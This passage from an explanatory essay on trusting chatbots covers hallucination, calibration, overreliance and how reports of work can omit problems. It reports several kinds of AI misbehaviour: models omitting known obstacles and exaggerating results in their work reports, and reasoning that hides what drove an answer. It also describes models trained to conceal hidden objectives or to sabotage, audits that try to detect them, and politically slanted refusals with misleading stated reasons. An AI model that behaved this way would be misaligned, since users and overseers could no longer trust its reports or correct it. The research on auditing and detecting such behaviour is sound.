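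This confidence is useful even when the stakes are low. In the low-stakes example, a right answer added 10, a wrong one subtracted 10, a check subtracted 2, and acting without checking was best when the answer was more than 80 per cent likely to be right. A user can therefore act on the 60 surer answers and check the other 40, averaging 6.4 per question. Without the confidence figures, the user would know only that the chatbot is right 78 per cent of the time, and would do best to check everything, averaging 5.8. If the chatbot gave 90 per cent confidence for every answer, a user who believed it would check nothing and average 5.6, which is less than with no confidence figures at all.

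A chatbot that gave every answer a confidence rating of 78 per cent would also be calibrated over these 100 questions, but its ratings wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to check. The ratings in the psychiatric triage test had much the same fault, since nearly all of them were high.

High-stakes decisions call for very high confidence, which is harder to verify, because it takes about 1,500 right answers in a row to confirm a figure of 99.8 per cent. A chatbot may be well calibrated between 50 and 90 per cent, where errors are common enough to count, while nobody knows whether it is right 99.8 per cent of the time when it gives that figure.

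Some researchers doubt that a chatbot's stated confidence reflects anything inside the model. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that a language model only continues text in likely ways, and that nothing internal separates a true continuation from a false one. However, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, cite earlier experiments in which a model's replies about its own certainty, and the activity inside its network, helped to predict whether an answer was right. This counts against the claim that there is no internal difference at all. A model can't check a birthday against the world, but its internal activity may differ between a date that appeared a thousand times in its training text and one that never appeared.

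### Why models guess

Models often answer when they have no basis for an answer, which is puzzling if they have some information about their own uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Kalai and colleagues trace such answers to both stages of training.

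In the first stage of training, a model learns to assign probabilities to pieces of text. Anyone could then use these probabilities to test whether a statement is valid, by accepting only statements above some cutoff. Kalai and colleagues prove that, apart from small correction terms, the model's error rate when it generates text is at least twice the error rate of this test. A model can learn to recognise spelling mistakes, and rarely makes them, because spelling follows patterns. But it can't work out a birthday it has never seen from other people's birthdays.

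For arbitrary facts like these, the hallucination rate after the first stage should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear only once. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing's method for estimating what a sample has missed. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species seen only once, the next bird has roughly a 20 per cent chance of being a new species. In the same way, the number of facts that appear once in the training text can be used to estimate how many never appear. The model has learned that a question about a birthday usually gets a date, so it gives one.

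This would happen even if the training text contained no errors, but it doesn't make hallucination inevitable, because a chatbot can reply that it doesn't know. It also doesn't explain every hallucination. Books and papers are usually mentioned many times, yet models have often invented references to them. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this is because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

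Post-training ought to teach models to admit ignorance, but developers choose models and methods partly by their scores on standard tests, most of which treat "I don't know" as a wrong answer. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for it. On such a test, a student who guesses a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, while a student who leaves a blank has none. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's older models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

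| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

o4-mini's share of right answers was two percentage points higher than GPT-5-thinking-mini's, but it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. If each wrong answer counted as minus one point, o4-mini would score −51 and GPT-5-thinking-mini −4.

Kalai and colleagues propose setting the penalty for an error to match the confidence that a question calls for. If that confidence is t, a right answer earns 1 point, a blank earns 0 and an error loses t/(1 − t) points. Someone who has a chance p of being right can expect p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t) points from answering. This is positive when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. So a penalty of 1 makes answering worthwhile above 50 per cent confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75 per cent and a penalty of 9 above 90 per cent.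 This is the same calculation used earlier to work out when acting on an answer is better than ignoring it, with the gain from a right answer set to 1. In the high-stakes example, where an error did 100 times as much harm as a right answer did good, a matching test would deduct 100 points for each error.

The test-taker also has to be told the penalty for a wrong answer, so Kalai and colleagues want it included in each question. In a 2026 experiment, they gave SimpleQA's 4,326 questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. To reduce hallucinations, each model answered every question twice and gave no final answer if its two attempts disagreed. This cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from about 28 to 9 per cent of the questions, but also cut its right answers from 71 to 61 per cent. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the method. When the questions included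 the scoring rule, the method improved every model's score at every penalty.

In the same experiment, models told to answer only if they were sure declined more often when the stated penalty was higher. But without the consistency check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which means that less than 75 per cent of their answers were right at the first penalty and less than 90 per cent at the second, even though the second came with an instruction to answer only when more than 90 per cent sure. The questions were obscure and the models dated from late 2025, so the shortfall may be smaller for ordinary questions or newer models.

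The argument that accuracy scores reward guessing is arithmetic and hard to dispute. It is less certain how much hallucination would fall if the scores changed. Kalai and colleagues tested which method a developer would prefer, but did not train a model on the new scores. They also concede that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, so a chatbot that responds well to stated penalties could still misjudge how much a wrong answer would matter to an ordinary user.

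### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, runs a benchmark that penalises wrong answers. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). The October 2026 revision, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, removed questions that had become too easy. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer.

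Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79 per cent right and a net score of 67, so it must have answered about 12 per cent of the questions wrongly and given no full answer to the remaining 9 per cent. The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, which takes the questions a model failed to get right and measures the share it answered wrongly instead of declining. Fable 5.2's rate is about 57 per cent (between 51 and 63, allowing for rounding), which means that on questions it can't answer correctly, it is more likely than not to give a wrong answer. About 87 per cent of all the answers it gave were right, so the rate should not be read as the share of its answers that were false.

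Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4 per cent. Whatever they know, they can have given wrong answers to no more than about 4 per cent of the questions. To see what the difference is worth, compare Fable 5.2 with an imaginary model that knows only half the answers but has a 4 per cent hallucination rate:

| | Right | Wrong | Score if an error costs 1 | Score if an error costs 9 |
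|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 67 | −29 |
| Imaginary cautious model | 50% | 2% | 48 | 32 |

The better-informed model is more useful when penalties for wrong answers are small, and the cautious model is more useful when they are large. The benchmark's ranking by net score suits users who would act on any answer more likely to be right than wrong, which is a low standard for medicine.

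A model can have a low hallucination rate without having much knowledge. The third-lowest rate on the current list, 8 per cent, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model. On the earlier set of questions, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* recorded the lowest rate, 1 per cent, for another tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B. According to OpenAI, this can happen because a model with no knowledge of, say, Māori can simply respond that it doesn't know when asked a question in the language, while a model with some knowledge has to work out whether it has enough to answer.

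A good model may find completely unfamiliar subjects easier to handle than half-familiar ones. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* reports a test in which 57 models were asked about 200 invented species of microbe and told they could answer "NA". GPT-5 correctly declined 97.5 per cent of the time, and GPT-5 nano, a much smaller relative, 99.5 per cent. Hallucination rates across all the models ranged from 0.5 to 92 per cent, so the choice of model makes an enormous difference. However, success with invented microbes is weak evidence that a model will answer reliably about a real drug that appears in three case reports.

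Hallucination rates also depend on how a company sets up its test. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2 per cent. About three hours later, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had revised that figure to 2 per cent and the rate for the older GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2 to 9.4 per cent. OpenAI said the corrected figures gave the best estimate of the models' performance. Astra's rate was much lower than Sol's in both versions, so the comparison between the models is more reliable than either figure for Astra.

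### What readers do with a confident answer

A model may have useful information about its own uncertainty that never reaches the reader. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) compared models' internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities they gave to possible answers, with people's confidence in the same answers. People who read the models' usual explanations overestimated how accurate the answers were. Longer explanations made them more confident still, even though the answers were no more accurate. Changing the wording to match each model's internal confidence made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

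A conversational style can have a similar effect. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar with 477 people who thought they were helping to test a health assistant. Each person asked it one question and received false information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. People who received a more conversational answer found the information more credible than those who received a less conversational one.

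Liao and Sundar also gave some people a warning icon and others a button for checking whether evidence supported the answer. The icon alone did not reduce trust. Only people who clicked a button trusted the chatbot less, and nearly half of those who could choose whether to click did. Those who chose to click may have been more sceptical to begin with, so the check may not explain all of their lower trust. The icon result is clearer, and it suggests that the general warnings chatbots display under their answers may not reduce trust either.

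Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied what happens to a reader's own sense of not knowing. In five experiments with 3,132 people, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. Some people could get advice from an AI model, and everybody could decline to answer. The researchers had picked details that online text seldom mentions, so the advice was nearly always wrong. These are the shares of answers in which people declined, when no money was at stake:

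| Experiment | Without AI advice | With AI advice available |
|---|---|---|
| 1a: live model | 36% | 6% |
| 1b: recorded answers | 44% | 3% |
| 2: people also rated their confidence | 17% | 1% |
| 3: no confidence ratings | 32% | 2% |
| 4: advice appeared without a request | 35% | 1% |

In the second experiment, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 without AI advice and 75.9 with it. Across the experiments that measured accuracy, people without advice answered 27.5 per cent of the questions correctly, and people with it answered 9.2 per cent correctly.

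Paying people for accuracy made them somewhat more careful. Some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, so answering made sense only if they were more than 50 per cent sure. In the third experiment, which reminded people of the payments at every question, those with access to AI asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions on average instead of 5.3. They got 16 per cent right instead of 11, and declined to answer 8 per cent of the time instead of 2. They still lost about 6 cents per question, because they got about three-quarters of the questions wrong. People without AI lost about half a cent per question, mainly because they declined 41 per cent of the time.

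Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people who accepted the advice can't have been delegating sensibly, because the advice was wrong. That doesn't quite follow, since nobody had told the participants that the advice was bad. Someone who has found chatbots reliable about films might sensibly expect help with these questions too, and better models than the one in the experiment did answer many of them correctly. The drop in right answers is stronger evidence of harm, because some people must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out and accepted a wrong suggestion instead.

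The experiments also don't show whether people stop declining to the same extent when advice is usually right. If they do, the harm will be concentrated in the few cases where the advice is wrong. Quattrociocchi and colleagues call the general condition "epistemia", a feeling of knowing without the work of judging. They contrast a chatbot's single fluent answer with the results of older search engines, which listed documents that might disagree and so give the reader a reason to pause.

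### Confidence labels

One remedy is to show the reader how reliable an answer is likely to be. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, tested ways to do this, including labels, percentages, cautious wording and sources. They interviewed eight people, surveyed 1,000 and ran an experiment with 5,151, using questions about gardening, mathematics and medicine. Confidence and source indicators had small effects on how people saw the chatbot, and these effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right.

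The small size of the labels' effects is more disappointing than their disappearance once readers know whether an answer is right, since a label is meant to help before that point. People were also sceptical of medical answers whatever indicator came with them, so labels may have the least effect on medical questions, where a calibrated label would be especially useful.

The interviews suggest why labels may have so little effect. Some people took "85 per cent confidence" to mean an 85 per cent chance that the answer was right. Others thought it meant that 85 per cent of the answer was accurate, or that 85 per cent of it came from the cited source. One person thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already double-checked, and concluded, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Several switched between meanings during the same interview. Even a chatbot with perfectly calibrated confidence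 figures could therefore mislead anyone who misunderstood what they measured.

Labels can also make people trust answers too little. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier study in which highlighting the uncertain parts of answers reduced overreliance but led people to reject more correct answers. A better label would show what its number measures, for instance "about 9 in 10 answers like this one are correct", and link to a source. Someone would still have to grade enough similar answers to work out that number.

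### Explanations

An explanation can support an answer because the user can check the reasons. If the chatbot warns the cook that ibuprofen can irritate the stomach lining and that warfarin makes bleeding harder to stop, the cook can look up both facts, and then it doesn't matter how the chatbot came to mention them.

People also take a chatbot's explanation as a report of how it reached its answer, and trust the answer if the reasoning seems sensible. This works only if the stated reasons are the ones that produced the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models that write out their reasoning before answering. The models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it. If a model switched to that option when the hint appeared,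 the hint had very probably caused the change, and the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent. In the other cases, a reader would have seen an argument for the chosen option that left out what had prompted the choice.

Both models date from early 2025, and a model can easily follow a hint without writing anything down. When a problem is too hard to solve without intermediate steps, the model needs some of the written steps to reach its answer, so they should reveal more. But models can now do much more without writing. According to Transformer, Britain's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a human expert about half an hour, without written reasoning. In another test, models were told to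 answer one question while writing reasoning about something else, and only GPT-6 Astra succeeded. OpenAI acknowledges that when a model can control its written reasoning in this way, that reasoning is less trustworthy for detecting whether the model behaves as intended.

Users can test a stated reason by changing it. If a chatbot says that ibuprofen is safe for the cook because the cook's warfarin dose is low, the cook can describe a high dose in a new conversation. (In the same conversation, the earlier answer might influence the next one.) If the chatbot still says that ibuprofen is safe, the low dose probably didn't produce the first answer. If the answer changes, the dose does affect it, but the cook still needs a leaflet or a pharmacist to find out whether it affects it in the right way. If either confirms the reason, it no longer matters whether the chatbot described its own reasoning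 accurately.

As with other checks, explanations help novices least. For a patient who can't judge whether an account of blood clotting is correct, the detail may mainly make the answer longer. In the Steyvers experiments, added length raised people's confidence in answers without making the answers more accurate.

### Reports of work done

A chatbot that works with files, code or web pages usually finishes with a report of what it did. The user may not have watched the work, since people often delegate tasks so that they don't have to watch them. The report is good evidence when it points to something the user can inspect, such as a saved file, a web page or a repeatable test.

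A chatbot's report can mislead by leaving things out. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes the two tests behind the earlier finding that GPT-6.2 Astra more often omits known obstacles, such as a missing file. GPT-6.2 Sol also omitted them more often, but both models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks.

Omissions are harder to catch than false statements. Suppose a user asks for a summary of 12 monthly sales reports and the file for August is missing. The chatbot could summarise the other 11 without writing a false sentence, and a user who checked every figure against the files would find nothing wrong. The user would have to check that all 12 months were covered to notice the gap.

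When a chatbot reports no problems with a task, that is still some evidence that there were none, and the evidence is stronger if the chatbot usually reports the problems it meets. Suppose one task in ten has a problem. If the chatbot reports 80 per cent of problems and never invents one, about 2 per cent of the tasks it reports as problem-free had a problem. If it reports only 40 per cent, the figure is about 6 per cent. Either rate may be acceptable for a summary of sales figures that someone will read critically, but both are too high for a search of a patient's records for drug allergies.

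OpenAI found that it could substantially reduce these omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent. The models could therefore report many of the obstacles they had been leaving out. Users of other chatbots may get some of the same benefit by asking the chatbot, before it starts work, to list everything it can't open, run or confirm. A report that lists no problems is then stronger evidence that there were none, but the chatbot still can't report an obstacle it failed to notice.

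A chatbot's report can also list everything it did and still exaggerate what it achieved. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to speed up a program that takes 60 seconds to run. The chatbot cuts the time to 56 seconds and reports a major improvement, although a standard method would have cut it to 20. A programmer who knew that method would see that the chatbot had achieved only a tenth of the available gain. People who ask a chatbot to do work they couldn't do themselves seldom know what gain was available, so they should at least ask what measurements support any claim of success and what the best existing method would have achieved on the same task.

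## Undisclosed training and instructions

A chatbot can list the files it couldn't open, but it is a poor source on how its maker trained it, because it can draw only on what its training text and prompt happen to contain about the subject. Most users have no better source, and may not know what text and ratings shaped the model, what instructions the system prompt contains, or how the network gets from a question to an answer.

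A company knows its chatbot's training data and system prompt and could publish them, but nobody has a full account of how the network reaches an answer. The philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process *epistemically opaque* to anyone who doesn't know everything about it that bears on whether to believe the result. By this definition, the system prompt is opaque only to people outside the company, but a large network is opaque to its developers too.

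A slant can enter a chatbot at several points. Suppose a company wants its chatbot to speak well of a certain government. It could reward favourable answers in post-training, and the preference would stay in the model wherever it ran. It could also add a line to the system prompt, which would take effect within minutes and last until someone deleted it. The model may also pick up the slant unintentionally from training text that happens to praise the government, and the company may not know.

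### What companies publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies on what they tell the public. For the most recent edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, checked 13 companies against 100 items of information. The average score was 41, down from 58 a year earlier. These are the results for IBM, which came top, and for six companies with well-known chatbots:

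| Company | Total out of 100 | Items on how it acquired training data | Items on how the model should behave |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 100% | 100% |
| Anthropic | 46 | 25% | 100% |
| Google | 41 | 33% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 35 | 8% | 75% |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 17% | 75% |
| Alibaba | 26 | 17% | 50% |
| xAI | 14 | 0% | 75% |

The last column covers four items, one of which is the system prompt of at least one product. Of the seven companies, all but IBM disclosed a larger share of these items than of the items on training data. IBM disclosed everything in both columns. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage openness about data, but IBM's score shows that a company can still choose to be open.

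Companies' secrecy has grown less than the fall in the average suggests, because 55 of the 100 items were new and the researchers made others stricter. The index also gives credit for disclosure, whatever the company discloses, so a score doesn't show whether a model is slanted. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so people who rely on the published results can't tell how many of the questions a model was trained on.

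The EU's AI Act requires any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU to publish a summary of the model's training data, following a template from the EU's AI Office. According to Wan and colleagues, the duty took effect on 2 August 2025, with penalties from 2 August 2026, and it applies whether or not a company has signed the EU's voluntary code of practice. The Act also requires technical documentation for regulators and for businesses that build on the model, but not for the public. Readers could learn from a public summary that a model had trained on a lot of state media, but not how much that had changed its answers or what its system prompt contains.

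### Whether a reliable system needs to be open

Computational reliabilists hold that opacity alone is no reason to distrust a system that people have shown to be reliable. Similarly, people were right to take aspirin for some seventy years before anyone knew how it worked, because it did work. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defended computational reliabilism for computer simulations in 2018, and Durán and Karin Jongsma applied it to medical AI in 2021.

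Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, set out the theory before criticising it. A belief is justified if it results from a reliable process, meaning one that tends, in the relevant contexts, to produce true beliefs and not false ones. Nobody has to be able to follow the process step by step. But people who rely on it should be able to give reasons for thinking it reliable, and these can come from four sources:

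- verification and validation, which test whether the program does what its designers intended and whether its results match the world;
- robustness analysis, which tests whether the results hold up when conditions change;
- the history of successes and failures with the system;
- expert knowledge.

Most of this evidence comes from outside the network, so it is available even when the network is opaque.

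Schmidt and Blatt accept that people can sometimes reasonably rely on an opaque system, but they think the theory needs changes. They attribute reliability to the person and the machine together. They describe a rescue robot that maps radiation from solid objects only. A police officer who knows this can use the map well, while one who doesn't might think a contaminated laboratory is safe. The British medical experiment, in which people using a model did worse than the model alone, illustrates the same point. Schmidt and Blatt add that most users can't assess reliability themselves and need independent certifiers to do it. On their view, the public doesn't need full transparency, but certifiers it can trust need access to information about the system's main components, design choices and expected problems.

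Ordinary accuracy tests can miss a slant confined to a few topics. Suppose a chatbot answers 90 per cent of a 1,000-question test correctly, and its maker wants it to mislead users on a subject that only five of the questions cover. If it gets all five wrong, its score falls by about half a percentage point. Chance alone could move the score by almost two points in either direction, so no one would notice the drop.

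Reliabilists can reply that their definition already covers this case. The chatbot is unreliable in one context and reliable in others, so beliefs about the slanted subject are unjustified, while beliefs about drug interactions are unaffected. This seems right, so opacity by itself is not a reason for general distrust. But to apply the theory, a user has to know which subjects to exclude, and the user can't know this if the slant is undisclosed. A slant can also do more harm than the same number of scattered mistakes. If a chatbot gives everyone the same false account of an election, the errors push public opinion in one direction instead of canceling out.

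### How much a test or an audit should reassure

Tests can still help, depending on how much more often clean models pass them than slanted ones. Suppose that 5 per cent of models have a hidden slant. Slanted models pass an accuracy test 95 per cent of the time and clean models 98 per cent. An audit that looks specifically for slants passes 25 per cent of slanted models and 95 per cent of clean ones. All these figures are invented. Out of 10,000 models, 500 would be slanted and 9,500 clean, with these results:

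| | Slanted models that pass | Clean models that pass | Share of passing models that are slanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy test | 475 | 9,310 | 4.9% |
| Audit | 125 | 9,025 | 1.4% |

Passing the accuracy test barely changes the chance that a model is slanted, because slanted models pass nearly as often as clean ones. The test may still be an excellent measure of accuracy. Passing the audit cuts the chance of a slant by more than two-thirds. Failing the audit would be a reason to investigate a model, but not to conclude that it is slanted, because 375 slanted models and 475 clean ones would fail.

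### Finding what researchers have hidden

Researchers test how many hidden slants a real audit catches by planting some in a model and asking others to find them. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue high scores from the automated raters used in post-training, even where the raters' preferences were mistaken. The training text included invented documents describing those preferences, such as higher scores for recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the model not to reveal its objective. Four teams who had not been told about the objective searched the model for problems. The three teams with access to the model's internal workings and training data found the objective. The fourth team, which could only ask the model questions, did not find it.

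An ordinary user is in much the same position as the fourth team, but with less time and skill. That team's single failure is weak evidence that questions alone can't reveal a hidden objective, but later work supports the weaker claim that they often don't. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, and had an automated investigator try to identify the behaviour in each. The investigator ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. It succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts with ordinary conversation alone, and in 58 per cent with the most effective extra tool. That tool used a second model to write many passages for the model being tested to continue as plain text, outside the usual question-and-answer format.

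Tools for inspecting the network's internals helped less than this, which is surprising given the earlier experiment. But the best tools still needed access that an ordinary chat page doesn't provide. The training method also made a large difference. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate across all tools was only 22.2 per cent.

Conversation worked best for finding behaviours that appear in ordinary answers, such as flattery, and much worse for some that appear only on certain subjects. One model expressed scepticism about regulating AI only when specific legislation came up. The investigator found this in 1 of 16 attempts by conversation and in 15 of 16 with the best tool. A user who chats with a model for a month about many things may therefore learn whether it flatters but miss a slant of this kind.

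If the invented audit caught slanted models only as often as this investigator did, a pass would be weaker evidence that a model wasn't slanted. A pass would lower the chance of a slant from 5 per cent to about 3.5 per cent if the audit used conversation alone, and to 2.3 per cent if it used the best tool. These figures still assume that 5 per cent of clean models fail. *AuditBench* can't test that assumption, because all its models had something to find.

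Other results are more encouraging. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Anthropic, July 2025) describes an automated investigator that uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated investigator identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and flagged neither of two harmless ones. But the saboteurs had not been trained in concealment, and three is a small sample. A method that catches only half of all saboteurs would catch three out of three about 12 per cent of the time.

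A model that recognises an audit might also behave better during it, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise more diffusely in training. On the other hand, the investigator in *AuditBench* was a small model, and stronger ones may find more. An audit should therefore reassure users most when the auditors had access to the model's internals and training data and have published how often their method finds the kind of slant in question.

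### The altered Grok prompt

Even a thorough audit of a model doesn't cover later changes to its system prompt. On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, began inserting remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. xAI said that somebody had made an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3.15 that morning, Pacific time. The company said the change, which required Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, violated its policies and values. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review and have staff monitor the answers around the clock.

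Users noticed the change because Grok brought up South Africa when nobody had asked. If the instruction had applied only to questions about South Africa, users could have mistaken the answers for Grok's normal ones. If xAI's account is right, one unreviewed edit changed what Grok told people about a contested subject without any retraining, and tests run the day before would not have revealed the change.

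Undisclosed instructions make it reasonable to distrust a chatbot on political controversies in which people who control its prompt have an interest, at least until outsiders can monitor the prompt. They give much less reason to doubt the same chatbot on algebra. Publishing the prompt helps because readers can spot a suspicious line, but they still have to trust the company's claim that the published version is the one in use.

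### Political censorship in Chinese models

Chinese law gives companies a reason to slant their chatbots. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", and companies whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment before release. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones, in 100 separate conversations each. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek 36 per cent, Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. None of the American models refused more than 2.8 per cent of the time.

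Users can look elsewhere when a model refuses to answer, but they may not notice when an answer is false. About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. But only 8 per cent of responses from BaiChuan and ChatGLM were completely inaccurate, which is within the American range. The evidence of higher refusal rates is therefore more consistent across the Chinese models than the evidence of false answers.

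On 30 less sensitive questions, the gap in refusals between Chinese and American models was much smaller. This is what one would expect from censorship, since models that were worse, or trained on different text, should have done about as badly on these questions too. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, came out before the rules took effect, which also fits censorship, though its academic origins might also explain its low refusal rate. Pan and Xu stress that their study can't prove that regulation caused the differences. Asking in English didn't solve the problem, because the language made less difference than the model's country of origin.

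Some of the models have the information they fail to give. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) found that Alibaba's Qwen3 models often made false statements about the Tiananmen protests, Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs, but occasionally answered the same questions correctly. The researchers had picked the questions that drew the least accurate answers, so the results don't show how often the models give false answers in general. Users have reason to distrust a model that gives conflicting answers to the same question in separate conversations, though consistent answers can also be false.

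A 5 per cent starting chance of a slant is far too low for questions like these. If a user starts at 50 per cent, a model that passes the invented audit still has about a 21 per cent chance of being slanted. Distrust is reasonable here on subjects that the Chinese government is known to censor, and on closely related ones. These results are not evidence about whether the same model is right about warfarin.

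### Slants without an order from anyone

Models built outside a country can pick up its government's slant from their training text. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, found that data developers use for training contained material the Chinese state had scripted or curated. To test its effect, they trained Llama 2, an older Meta model, further on such material. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, reports that after only 6,400 examples, the retrained model's answer was more favourable to Beijing than the original's almost 80 per cent of the time.

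The researchers couldn't retrain commercial models in this way, so they asked them the same political questions in Chinese and in English. If language made no difference, the Chinese answer would be the more favourable one about half the time. According to Osmonbekov, it was more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions in these shares of comparisons:

| Model | Chinese answer more favourable |
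|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus | 88.2% |

These are older models, and the comparison doesn't show which answer was closer to the truth. Across 37 countries, models also tended to describe countries with less press freedom more favourably in the local language than in English. That pattern is only a correlation, but the retraining experiment shows how state media could produce it. There is no evidence that the American companies wanted this result. Someone who reads both languages can check for such a slant without access to the training data by asking the same question in each language and comparing the answers.

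Chatbots can also refuse requests in line with a government's wishes, even for users outside its territory. In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's content decisions, ran tests from Australia on ten models. The models refused 34 per cent of requests for politically critical material about countries that restrict such speech, compared with 14 per cent for countries that allow it. Osmonbekov reports that Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping and fulfilled all five about Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests for political material, so the pattern is not inevitable in language models.

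Models sometimes gave misleading reasons for refusing. The Oversight Board's *An Export We Don't Want* notes that some responses cited a supposed policy against criticising any world leader, although the same model would readily criticise leaders of freer countries. A user can check whether such a rule exists by trying the same request with another leader's name.

Some slants have no neutral answer to compare them with. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures and measured how positive each description was. The results differed between models from different regions, and American models differed among themselves on progressive values. An accuracy test could miss these differences, because two descriptions of a politician can both be true and still give opposite impressions. A reader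 can trust the dates a description gives for a politician's time in office, which are easy to check, and still distrust the impression it gives of how well the politician governed.

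## Answers that someone else gains from

Slanted answers can be unintended, but some would earn somebody money or votes. Paaßen and colleagues argue that such a conflict of interest can justify distrust even of a system that works exactly as promised. In their example, a health insurer uses a program to estimate people's future risk of illness, and raises premiums or refuses cover based on its scores. A customer whose premium goes up would probably distrust the program even if independent agencies had certified it, and Paaßen and colleagues think the customer could be right. The insurer earns more if the program overestimates risk, the customer can't see how it works, and perhaps no machine should make such decisions. They count the insurer's motive as a reason for distrust even if the program doesn't overestimate risk. They call a justified, careful stance towards particular uses of AI *healthy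 distrust*.

A certificate of accuracy covers only how well the scores predict illness, so a customer could still lose their insurance because of a perfectly accurate score. However, a customer who accepts the score and objects only to what the insurer does with it is opposing a policy, not distrusting the program in the sense used here. Better evidence of accuracy could remove distrust, but it wouldn't weaken that opposition.

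Paaßen and colleagues borrow the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between a *risk*, which is possible damage that results from one's own decision, and a *danger*, which comes from outside. Getting wet in the rain was once a danger, but where umbrellas are easy to buy, anyone who leaves home without one is taking a risk. The insurer takes a risk by using the program, while the customer, who had no say, faces a danger. Because Luhmann connects trust only with risk, Paaßen and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to expect people in the customer's position to trust the AI, though they can still criticise the institution that uses it.

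The cook with the warfarin question takes a risk by choosing to ask a chatbot. But people can take a risk only if they know about it. If a drug company secretly paid for a chatbot to recommend its painkiller, the cook would face a danger without knowing it. Telling the cook about the payment would turn that danger into a risk, if the cook could do something about it, such as asking elsewhere.

### What a motive justifies by itself

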